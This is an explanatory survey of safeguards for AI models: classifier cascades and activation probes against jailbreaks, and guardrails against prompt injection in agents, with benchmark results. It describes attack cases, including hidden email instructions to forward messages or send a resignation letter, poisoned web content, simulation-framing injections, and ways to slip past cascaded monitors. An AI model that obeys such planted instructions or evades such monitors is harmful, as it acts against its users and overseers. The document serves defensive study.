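Anthropic's first production-scale cascade used two separate classifiers. The smaller one used a third as much compute as the larger, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger one. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that, so escalating less traffic would save very little, and escalating none would still leave the total at 0.33 units.

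A probe removes almost all of that fixed compute. The production system escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so its compute is roughly 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

The probe can escalate 5.5% of ordinary conversations because escalation triggers a further check rather than a refusal. A check that refused that many would be unusable, but users usually notice nothing when the probe escalates, except perhaps a short delay. The complete system flags 0.05% of traffic, so it clears more than 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe escalates.

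Cascades can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and human responders.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if either check can block an attack by itself and their errors are independent.

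A cascade doesn't meet the first condition, though it does reduce false positives. It blocks an attack only if the fast check escalates it and the slower check then flags it, so it misses any attack that either check misses. Claude Code's two-step check therefore misses 17% of dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for its fast first check alone. The difference implies that the slower check cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions it received.

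Independence is harder to get. For checks that miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two 10% miss rates and no correlation, the answer is 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 it is 10%, so the second check adds nothing. Classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to find the same attacks difficult. An attacker also makes matters worse by trying variations until one gets past everything, so the attacks that matter most are the ones where the errors coincide.

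Checks that make different errors are still worth combining. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even though a weaker check decided what the strong one would read. They think this happened because the weak check cleared many harmless prompts that the strong one would have flagged by mistake, while clearing few real attacks. They also warn that the benefit may disappear under attack, since someone who finds a prompt that reliably scores low on the weak check can bypass the strong one.

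The production system averages the scores of its two checks as well as running them in sequence. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system flags anything with a final score above zero. A disguised attack might score 3 on the probe and −1 on the classifier, for a final score of 1.2. The system flags it, although the classifier alone would not have. A harmless chemistry question might score 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier, for a final score of −0.7, so the user gets an answer.

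This helps most when the two checks make different mistakes. The probe and the larger classifier differed more in how they ranked the red-teamers' exchanges by suspiciousness than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and larger classifier.

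One plausible reason for the difference is that a model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, and that meaning may show up in its activations even when a separate classifier has failed to decode the text. This explanation fits a study by Youstra and others, cited in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

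Anthropic says that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. But the 2025 study noted that probes might be less robust under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. The red-teamers' exchanges can't settle this, because the red-teamers were attacking other classifiers.

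### The system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tested the finished system in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system scored conversations but didn't act on the results. It would have refused 0.05% of the conversations. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts attacking it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody in the programme got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

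The table compares this system with its three predecessors. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a steady rate. They are not from the paper.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 | 0.073% |
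| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and not in much doubt. Part of it came from newer classifier models and faster software, but the last eightfold drop is almost exactly the size calculated for the cascade.

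The improvement in robustness is much less certain. All four intervals overlap, and the production system's runs from near zero to well above the original system's measured rate. If the production system were no better than the original, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in seven. The production system is even harder to distinguish from the cascade before it, because at that cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce at most one vulnerability about half the time.

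Pooling the counts gives a firmer result. Together, the three systems that judge whole exchanges had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty if there were no real difference. This is reasonable evidence that judging whole exchanges helps, but it doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break.

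The tests also changed between systems. For the last two, four new questions replaced old ones, and participants received the old questions and their marking schemes for practice. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Practice should have helped the attackers, but lower pay for partial success may have discouraged some submissions, so it is hard to tell whether these changes raised or lowered the count. The four systems also protected three different models.

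A footnote about the earlier cascade is more worrying than the wide intervals. Participants in the bounty programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions in the required detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The production system's clean record comes from the same kind of bounty programme, so it shows that the system withstood those participants for the bounties offered, but a determined expert team might do better.

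Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but that compares it with the 0.38-point rise in refusals reported in the first paper. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two systems in between refused slightly less than the production system does. Those rates came from the first week of live use rather than a month of shadow deployment, so small differences may mean nothing.

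### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's probe reads every layer and checks the response too. Cybersecurity is harder to police than chemical weapons in one respect, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

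The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a request for help with an attack can sit inside a very large codebase. A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 500 harmful tokens score 10 and the other 899,500 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but any one of 900,000 scores can then trigger a false alarm. One version built this way flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The team selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, with weights learned in training, and then uses the highest of these averages. This keeps a short harmful passage from being diluted and reduces the effect of isolated spikes.

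The table gives error rates for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. "Rewritten attacks" are requests that another model worked into a story.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
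| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe (learned weights over the whole prompt) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe (highest ten-token window) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

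The selected probe largely solves the length problem, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Multi-turn and rewritten attacks remain a serious weakness. The moving-average probe catches more of them, but it flags 13.6% of long harmless prompts and, in a separate test, 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

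The selected probe's overall error score is 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team's scoring counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This is sensible for a service where attacks are rare, but it means that a probe can miss two in five rewritten attacks and still get a good score.

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google's has two thresholds. A very low probe score clears the prompt, a very high one flags it immediately, and only prompts with scores in between go to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error score than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could still have a lower error score than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars on these results are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

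These findings informed probes that Google has since put into Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Following a long agent session

An agent may work for hours, and much of a harmful session can be ordinary. Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Beam that keeps a small running summary of the session and updates it at every token, so each score can reflect much earlier events. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

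They also addressed the labelling problem more directly. A language model divided the training conversations into separate requests, actions and explanations and labelled each one, instead of giving each conversation a single label. This produced over a million labelled pieces. In a matched comparison, a probe trained on these labels located harmful requests far better than one trained on whole-session labels, scoring 0.90 against 0.64 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The whole-session probe was slightly better at recognising that a session contained harm somewhere. Precise location matters when an operator wants to stop one harmful step and let the rest of the work continue.

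With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the calibration data, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted with the same policy, detected 72.7%. Only the probe had been trained on a million examples of this exact task, so the result doesn't show that probes are better than text classifiers in general. The two were close at detecting whether a session contained anything harmful, with the probe at 94.1% and Kimi K3 at 92.6%. At a stricter setting, aimed at flagging 1% of harmless sessions, the probe's detection rate for individual pieces fell to 65.0% and Kimi K3's to 27.7%.

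False alarms were much rarer in ordinary programming work. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3, judging each session as a whole, flagged 0.03%. Both rates are far below 5% because the calibration data was deliberately difficult.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan had made against Beam. Adding the probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested, down from 77 without the probe. But the agent had made these attacks against Beam without the probe, so it couldn't learn which attempts the probe would flag and adapt.

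## Detecting instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injections reach an agent through the web pages, files and emails it reads on its user's behalf. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them, and any agent that summarises one of their inboxes may follow the hidden instruction. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this kind of attack "agent hijacking".

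### Why planted text can work

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. Before each step, the agent's software builds this sequence from the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned, adding markers to show where each part came from. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned from examples to treat text differently depending on the marker before it. No mechanism prevents it from following instructions that appear in the wrong part, such as a tool's output.

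SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types part of a database command into a form field meant for a surname, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. Language models don't allow this separation, because they receive instructions and data in the same input.

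A rule to ignore all instructions in fetched text would make an agent much less useful. Someone who asks an agent to install a program usually wants it to follow the steps in the program's documentation. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and a skilled attacker can write text that misleads it.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Training the model to respect the markers addresses the cause most directly. Each training example contains a user's instruction, and some also contain a planted instruction in the part reserved for outside data. The model learns to follow the user's instruction and treat the planted one as data. *StruQ* (2025) combines this training with reserved markers and a filter that removes those markers from outside text so that an attacker can't forge them. *SecAlign* (2025) shows the model two responses to each example, one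 obeying the user and one obeying the attacker, and trains it to prefer the first.

Training a model to rank instructions adds almost no delay, because no separate check has to run. It also raises no alarm, so an operator who sees only the agent's behaviour may not learn of an attack. The ranking is still a learned tendency that unfamiliar text can overcome. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants successfully attacked all 13 models, including a SecAlign model from Meta.

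### LlamaFirewall's two detectors

Two other methods run as separate checks around the model. Meta combined them in LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system for agents that it released in April 2025. Meta also uses the system in its own products, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025).

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier, with 86 million parameters, that scores how likely text from users or tools is to be malicious. If the score crosses the threshold, the system discards the text before the agent reads it. PromptGuard doesn't take the user's request into account. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* explains that it looks for phrasing typical of general-purpose jailbreaks, such as attempts to cancel the model's earlier instructions. A planted request that sounds like ordinary business can avoid that phrasing.

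AlignmentCheck examines the agent instead. A much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, receives the user's original request along with the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output, and judges whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. If not, LlamaFirewall stops the run. In Meta's example, a travel-planning agent reads a poisoned review site and starts summarising the user's private conversation to send to an outside server. Because this is unrelated to planning a trip, AlignmentCheck can catch it even if PromptGuard missed the planted text.

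This comparison works poorly when a harmful action fits the user's task. Dziemian and colleagues built their scenarios around such actions. In one, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read, which is a normal part of sorting an inbox. *AgentTrust* notes that a harmless action and a malicious one can look the same and differ only in their destination, content or scope. Vague requests make detection harder because almost any action is consistent with "deal with my inbox". Ordinary guard models don't solve this problem. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, reports that some were promising at detecting injections but left critical gaps in checking the agent's tool calls.

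Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents do office-style tasks while reading planted instructions. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives the results for each detector.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Combined system | 1.75% |

If the two detectors made independent errors, the combination would have let through about 1.2% (17.6% × 7.5/17.6 × 2.9/17.6). The actual figure is higher, so some attacks were hard for both, though the overlap was fairly small. A small overlap is plausible because one detector examines the incoming text and the other examines the agent's behaviour.

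Daniel Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that the protection also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%, a loss of about one in ten tasks they would otherwise have finished.

PromptGuard's results depend heavily on the test data. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that PromptGuard detected 97.5% of attacks in a private Meta dataset, at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless text. In Biswas's tests at the same false-positive rate, both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 missed most of the hijacks that used harmless wording. AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in another private dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since they come from attacks and agents of early 2025.

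### Stopping the attack without losing the task

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often existing guardrails stop an injection and still let the agent finish the user's task. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, the guardrails detected 58.57% of injections on average. Even when they detected a risk, they stopped fewer than 38% of the attacks, and the agent completed the user's task in under 3% of cases.

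Sun and colleagues' system, TRIAD, can send an agent's plan back for revision as well as allow or refuse it. Before each action, a guard model called Tri-Guard reads the user's task, the history, the available tools and the agent's plan. It writes a short analysis and chooses "proceed", "refuse" or "update". After an "update", the agent receives the analysis, revises its plan and submits it again, up to a fixed number of times. Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard on runs in which compromised agents still had a legitimate task to finish, and GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations for the training data.

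The table covers attacks that plant instructions in tool results. Each cell lists the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of user tasks completed. ToolSafe is an earlier system that rates each tool call and gives the agent a generic hint to try something safer.

| Agent's model | No guardrail | ToolSafe | TRIAD with Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% / 1.6% | 10.2% / 16.0% | 6.1% / 61.6% |
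| Kimi-2.5 | 60.2% / 57.7% | 2.9% / 10.1% | 7.7% / 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% / 36.4% | 4.7% / 10.2% | 6.1% / 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% / 70.4% | not tested | 11.4% / 72.8% |

ToolSafe let through fewer attacks than TRIAD on two of the three models where both ran, but it left most of the user's work unfinished, so attack rates alone are not enough to choose between them. The attacks used fixed templates, so TRIAD's figures don't show how well it would do against someone who studied Tri-Guard and rewrote an attack after each failure.

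### How often attacks succeed, and after how many tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

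Repeated prompt injection attempts succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates from the security company Gray Swan of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would reach 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. The actual rate probably grows more slowly because some targets are much harder than others, so attackers soon break the easy ones and spend most further attempts on the hard ones.

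In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message also concealed it from the user.

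Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is rare for real attackers, but they had only one turn. More worryingly, the attacks transferred well between models. The 44 attacks selected from those that beat Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. Other successful classes directly exploited the lack of an enforced boundary by imitating the model's own reasoning or the formatting that separates one speaker from another.

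Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. In Anthropic's September 2026 results, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5 the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

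These rates depend on how the test is run. The Decoder earlier reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after fifteen attempts. The September figure of 4.8% for the same model came from a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it also counted answers from an older model that takes over when a classifier flags a request.

Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. The table compares Fable 5.1 with and without injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test instead used attacks developed against an older Claude model, and its protected version also had a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

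| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, unprotected | Scenarios broken, unprotected | Successful attempts, protected | Scenarios broken, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
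| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes prevented more than three-quarters of the successful attempts but kept only two more scenarios from being broken, because an attacker who gets 200 attempts can succeed at least once even with a low success rate. Repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices, so the count of broken scenarios probably overstates the risk for most products. The attacker had also trained on the same 40 scenarios, although against earlier Claude models.

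None of the 1,100 attempts in the browser test succeeded, but the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. More importantly, nobody adapted those attacks to the protected system, so the result does not establish that the problem is solved.

The coding tests also showed that guardrails can conflict, because a safeguard against malicious users made innocent users easier to attack. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the system hands it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack occurred on a request that Opus 4.8 handled. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so this result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all of them.

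OpenAI's results are hard to compare with Anthropic's, partly because the companies disclose different things. VentureBeat noted that the system card for OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 didn't show how success changed over repeated attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates in August 2026 of 2.94% to 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that GPT-5.6 models processed. Direct user attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, which OpenAI's automated attacker generated, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The gap suggests that it is easier to teach a model that developers outrank users than to teach it which sentences in a document to obey, though the two sets of attacks may also differ in difficulty.

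A test of business tasks gave much worse results. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models on 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Their employer, Alice, sells AI security, so it has an interest in alarming results, just as model developers have an interest in reassuring ones. A buyer would do better to test an agent on its intended work than to rely on figures from either.

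### Keeping planted words away from the plan

Like the agent they protect, all these detectors are vulnerable because they have to interpret text or behaviour that an attacker can influence. *Parallax* (2026) argues that safety instructions in a prompt give no architectural guarantee, because the same model processes both the instructions and the attack. A separate guard model is better placed, but an attacker can look for text that deceives it too. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does.

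*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known design, in which one model plans and another reads. Suppose a user asks for an out-of-office reply that names whoever is covering for them, and the name is somewhere in the inbox. The planning model sees only this request, never the emails. It writes a short program that fetches recent emails, gets the colleague's name, inserts it into a reply and turns the reply on. Ordinary software runs the program, and the reading model, which has no access to tools, extracts the name from the emails.

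If one of those emails contains an instruction to send a resignation letter to the chief executive, the reading model may be completely fooled, but no letter goes out because the program has no step that sends one. Text in an email can't add steps to the program or change their order, however persuasive it is or however often the attacker tries, so p in the formula above is zero for that kind of attack.

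The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, but not all the data those actions use. The reading model could still return the wrong name, or an attacker's address where the program expects a colleague's. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and applies rules before a tool can use it. This protection is only as good as the rules someone has written. An email containing false information can also lead to a misleading summary without causing any forbidden action.

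The main drawback is reduced flexibility. A planner that can't read the inbox can't handle "do whatever Maria asks in her latest email", because the right actions depend on Maria's words. The system has to decline, ask the user to approve the steps, or let the email influence the plan and give up the guarantee. Programming tasks pose the same problem, because an agent often decides what to do next from an error message or a file it has just opened.

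On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. LlamaFirewall's loss was similar, at five percentage points, although the two tests used different agents. For an assistant with a narrow, predictable job, a seven-point loss seems acceptable in exchange for ruling out a whole class of attack. A fixed plan would restrict general-purpose agents more, so their developers are likely to keep relying on detectors, along with limits on what a deceived agent can do.

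## Checking an agent's permissions and actions before they run

A planted instruction that gets past every detector does most of its harm when the agent acts on it, so an operator can also check each action before it takes effect. The operator can check whether the agent is allowed to take that kind of action at all, and whether the particular action makes sense given what the user asked for. Fixed rules work well for permissions because the operator can write them in advance and ordinary software enforces them the same way every time. Judging whether an action makes sense usually takes a model, because it requires some understanding of the request.

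### One tool call from proposal to verdict

Suppose the planted email causes the mail assistant to request a tool call that would send the resignation letter to the chief executive. Before running the call, the harness (the software that carries out the model's tool calls) pauses at a point called a hook and passes the call to the guardrail's code.

That code checks the rules first because they are fast and need little computation. An allowlist names the tools the assistant may use. A scope limits what a tool can access, such as a single mailbox, and a spending limit caps how much money the assistant can spend or how many messages it can send. If the agent can run programs, a sandbox restricts the files and network addresses those programs can reach. The resignation letter could pass all of these rules, since the assistant may send mail, the chief executive is a colleague, and it is only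 one message.

A guard model then receives the call along with the user's request, and should detect that the two don't match. If it denies the call, the letter doesn't go out, but the assistant may also abandon the out-of-office reply. The guard model can instead return the call for revision, with a note that the user asked only for an automatic reply, or show the user the letter and wait for an answer. Revision works best here because the user gets the automatic reply without being interrupted.

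A stricter rule that let the assistant set automatic replies but not send new mail would have stopped the letter, whatever the guard model's output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistake can reach before the agent needs further authorisation. The agent's credentials, file permissions and network routes determine the blast radius, and a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce it. But most operators have to grant some powers that an agent could misuse, such as sending mail, because users need them.

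### Why the wording of a command isn't enough

Content classifiers look for harmful text, which a command to delete files doesn't contain. Programmers delete files routinely, and how serious a deletion is depends on facts outside the command, such as whether another copy exists and who owns the files. For example, one common command in Git, a version control system, discards every change since the last saved version. This is harmless if there are no changes but can otherwise destroy a day's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the product's classifier therefore receives the current state of the repository before it judges such a command. The classifier also receives information on whether a code upload is going to a public or private destination, because the same upload can be routine or a leak.

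Fixed rules can recognise some irreversible commands, including disguised ones. The May 2026 version of *AgentTrust* rewrites a command into plainer forms, checks every form against 170 rules, and keeps the most severe verdict. It gave the right verdict in 95.0% of its own 300 test scenarios. It scored 96.7% on 630 further scenarios, but with patched rules, so this was not a test on unseen cases.

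The June version of *AgentTrust* shows how much those scores depended on the tests. On a new set of realistic actions, most of them attacks whose danger depends on intent, the rules were right only 48% of the time. The author then added rules for cloud systems, which raised overall accuracy to 56%, but accuracy stayed at 29% on database actions and 50% on software dependencies. Four language models judging the same actions scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

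A rule that checks only the command has to treat a harmless action and a harmful one alike if their commands look the same. That is a good reason to expect a limit on how well such rules can work, though one author's failed attempt doesn't prove that nobody could write better ones.

When the first version of AgentTrust had a model judge every case, its accuracy fell to 88.0% and its false-positive rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. The second version uses the model only when the rules leave a case undecided, and follows the model's judgment only when its confidence is high. On the 630 older scenarios, this reduced missed threats from 6.1% to 0.9% without adding false positives.

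The second version also learns from the judge's verdicts. It turns clear-cut cases into new rules, which reduced the share of actions needing a judge from 50% to 44% in a simulated stream of traffic. For cases that depend on intent, reusing the verdict on the most similar past action was right only about 58% of the time, because harmful and harmless actions look alike. Giving the judge past cases to consider worked better, and accuracy rose from 70% to 84% when the system stored only cases on which two judges agreed.

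### A boundary around the agent's job

Some permissions are too broad to write as exact rules but clear enough to describe in words. For example, a ride-booking assistant should help with rides and shouldn't give medical advice, even though such advice is harmless in itself. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guardrail, which gives a guard model a list of the kinds of request that each agent exists to handle. The guard model then allows or blocks each user message and each final response.

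The team compared several ways of describing the boundary, using messages to four imaginary agents for office work, team chat, banking and travel. Some of the hardest messages were sensible requests sent to the wrong agent, such as a banking request to the travel agent.

| What the guard model received | Out-of-scope messages caught | All unwanted messages approved | Legitimate messages blocked |
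|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of forbidden requests | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| List of allowed requests | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed requests, refined once | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Refined list plus forbidden requests | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden requests caught 87.2% of outright attacks but did badly on out-of-scope messages, because nobody can list every request a travel agent shouldn't handle. Adding this list to the refined list of allowed requests caught more unwanted messages but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked.

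These results somewhat overstate how well the allowlist works, because the team used the same list to decide which answers were correct. A company whose list omits something its customers reasonably want would see more false positives. Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of interactions and wrongly allows under 2%.

However, Persona Guardrail doesn't inspect the tool calls between the request and the final response, so it would not detect the resignation letter being sent. Pal and colleagues designed it to guard against malicious users rather than planted instructions, and they plan to add checks on tool calls.

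### Different checks for different events

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oracle system of the same name that checks tool calls in applications where several agents work together. For example, one agent might query a database and pass a summary to another that sends notifications.

Within each agent, MAS-Guard uses a separate check for each kind of event. It checks user messages for attempts to override the agent's instructions, and tool results for planted instructions. For tool calls that change something, it checks whether the user's intent and the context support the change. The developer also writes a "charter" for each agent, which sets out its role, its capabilities and the messages it may send and receive. Ordinary software enforces exact requirements, such as which agents may contact each other, and a guard model checks whether a message fits the agent's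 role.

The possible verdicts are allow, reflect, confirm and block. "Reflect" gives the agent advice without stopping it, and "confirm" pauses for the user's approval. If the checks disagree, the strictest verdict applies.

In tests on six collections of attacks, MAS-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8% for agents using GPT-5.6 Terra, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Results were similar for two other models. But more than half of the improvement with Terra came from one collection, in which attacks make an agent waste effort on irrelevant reasoning. In a collection where attacks counted as successful only if a malicious tool ran, the rate fell from 44.6% to 13.2%.

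Kachuee and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The checks inside each agent alone reduced overall attack success to 7.8%, and adding the guard model's checks on messages between agents reduced it to 5.1%. The fixed checks alone barely helped, reducing it from 27.1% to 26.4%. Fixed permissions can still block actions they forbid, but these attacks probably misused tools and routes that the agents were allowed to use. In one test, a request about a single student's quiz grew into a request for every student's records. The route and message format were correct and the agent's own checks let it through, but the guard model blocked it because it exceeded the agent's role.

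MAS-Guard offers less protection when one of the agents belongs to another company and exposes only its incoming and outgoing messages. The guardrail can read those messages, but it can't see or stop that agent's tool calls.

Delegation also makes it harder to tell what the user wanted. When Claude Code passes part of a job to a second agent, the first agent's instructions appear where the user's would normally be, so anything in them looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions again before the results come back.

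### Letting the agent revise its plan

TRIAD's "update" verdict, which sends a plan back with an explanation, helps an agent finish the user's task after an attack. Sun and colleagues found that a guard model needs training to use this verdict well. They tested their guard model before and after training, averaging results across four agents. Before training, instructions planted in tool results succeeded 5.4% of the time, but the agents completed only 26.5% of the users' tasks. After training, these attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time and the agents completed 72.7% of tasks.

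The untrained model was safer mainly because it refused so much. An operator whose agent handles bank transfers might still prefer it, but most people who want an agent to sort their inbox would not. About 93% of the plans that the guard model sent back to the agent needed only one revision, and 2.5% reached the limit of three attempts, after which TRIAD stopped the run.

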